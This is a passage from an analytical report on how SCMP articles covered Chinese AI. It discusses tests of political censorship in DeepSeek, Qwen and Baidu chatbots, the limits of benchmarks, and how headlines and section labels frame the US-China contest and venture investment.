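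The 22 per cent is an error rate on questions chosen for their political content, so it is weak evidence of how DeepSeek would do on homework or recipes. Developers also replace their models every few months, and newer versions may behave differently. A refusal alone doesn't show why a company blocked a subject. The Interim Measures might require it, or the company might go further than they require because the penalty for a mistake would hurt it much more than an unhelpful answer would.

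In a smaller test, *Controlling information in the age of AI* put the same questions in Chinese to three chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen and one from Baidu, using accounts with their location set to New York. All three gave answers that followed Beijing's official line, so the controls evidently did not depend on the user being in China. Benchmarks like those in Baidu's 2025 announcement would not reveal these controls. OCRBench, for example, tests how well a model reads text in images.

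### How the articles describe the US-China contest

Of Shen's three articles, the one on Baidu deals most directly with competition between Chinese and American AI. Its comparisons with OpenAI come from Baidu and are based on test scores. The background Shen added is about competition within China, where Baidu was the first large technology company to launch an LLM after ChatGPT but then faced challenges to its lead from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

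The venture capital article compares investment in China with investment worldwide. Quartz used similar data from PitchBook to compare China directly with the US, and said the gap between them "has never been wider". Shen's opening paragraph instead ties the investment to the Chinese government's policy goals. The article on the data plan covers growth targets within China, and its main source is the NDA.

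Some of the stronger wording is in the headlines and the summaries beneath them, which editors often write. The venture capital headline says chip and AI firms "dominate" Chinese deals, while Shen's first sentence says only that the largest investments "are increasingly coming from" such sectors. Preqin's totals for 2023 fit Shen's wording better. Chips, at US$22.2 billion, and AI, at US$12 billion, made up a little over 40 per cent of the roughly US$79 billion that investors put into Greater China that year, and clean technology, which the headline omits, drew more money than AI. The summary of the Baidu story repeats the company's claim that X1 matched DeepSeek R1, but only the body of the article mentions that Baidu published no results for it.

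The newspaper's section labels also affect the framing. The SCMP filed Chow's story about Zhipu and Huawei chips under "tech war", with a headline stating that Zhipu "breaks US chip reliance", although the article attributed that claim to the company. Shen's three stories appeared under the milder labels "Policy", "Tech Trends" and "Big Tech". Three articles are too few to show whether this reflects Shen's choice of subjects, Shen's assignments or an editor's filing habits.
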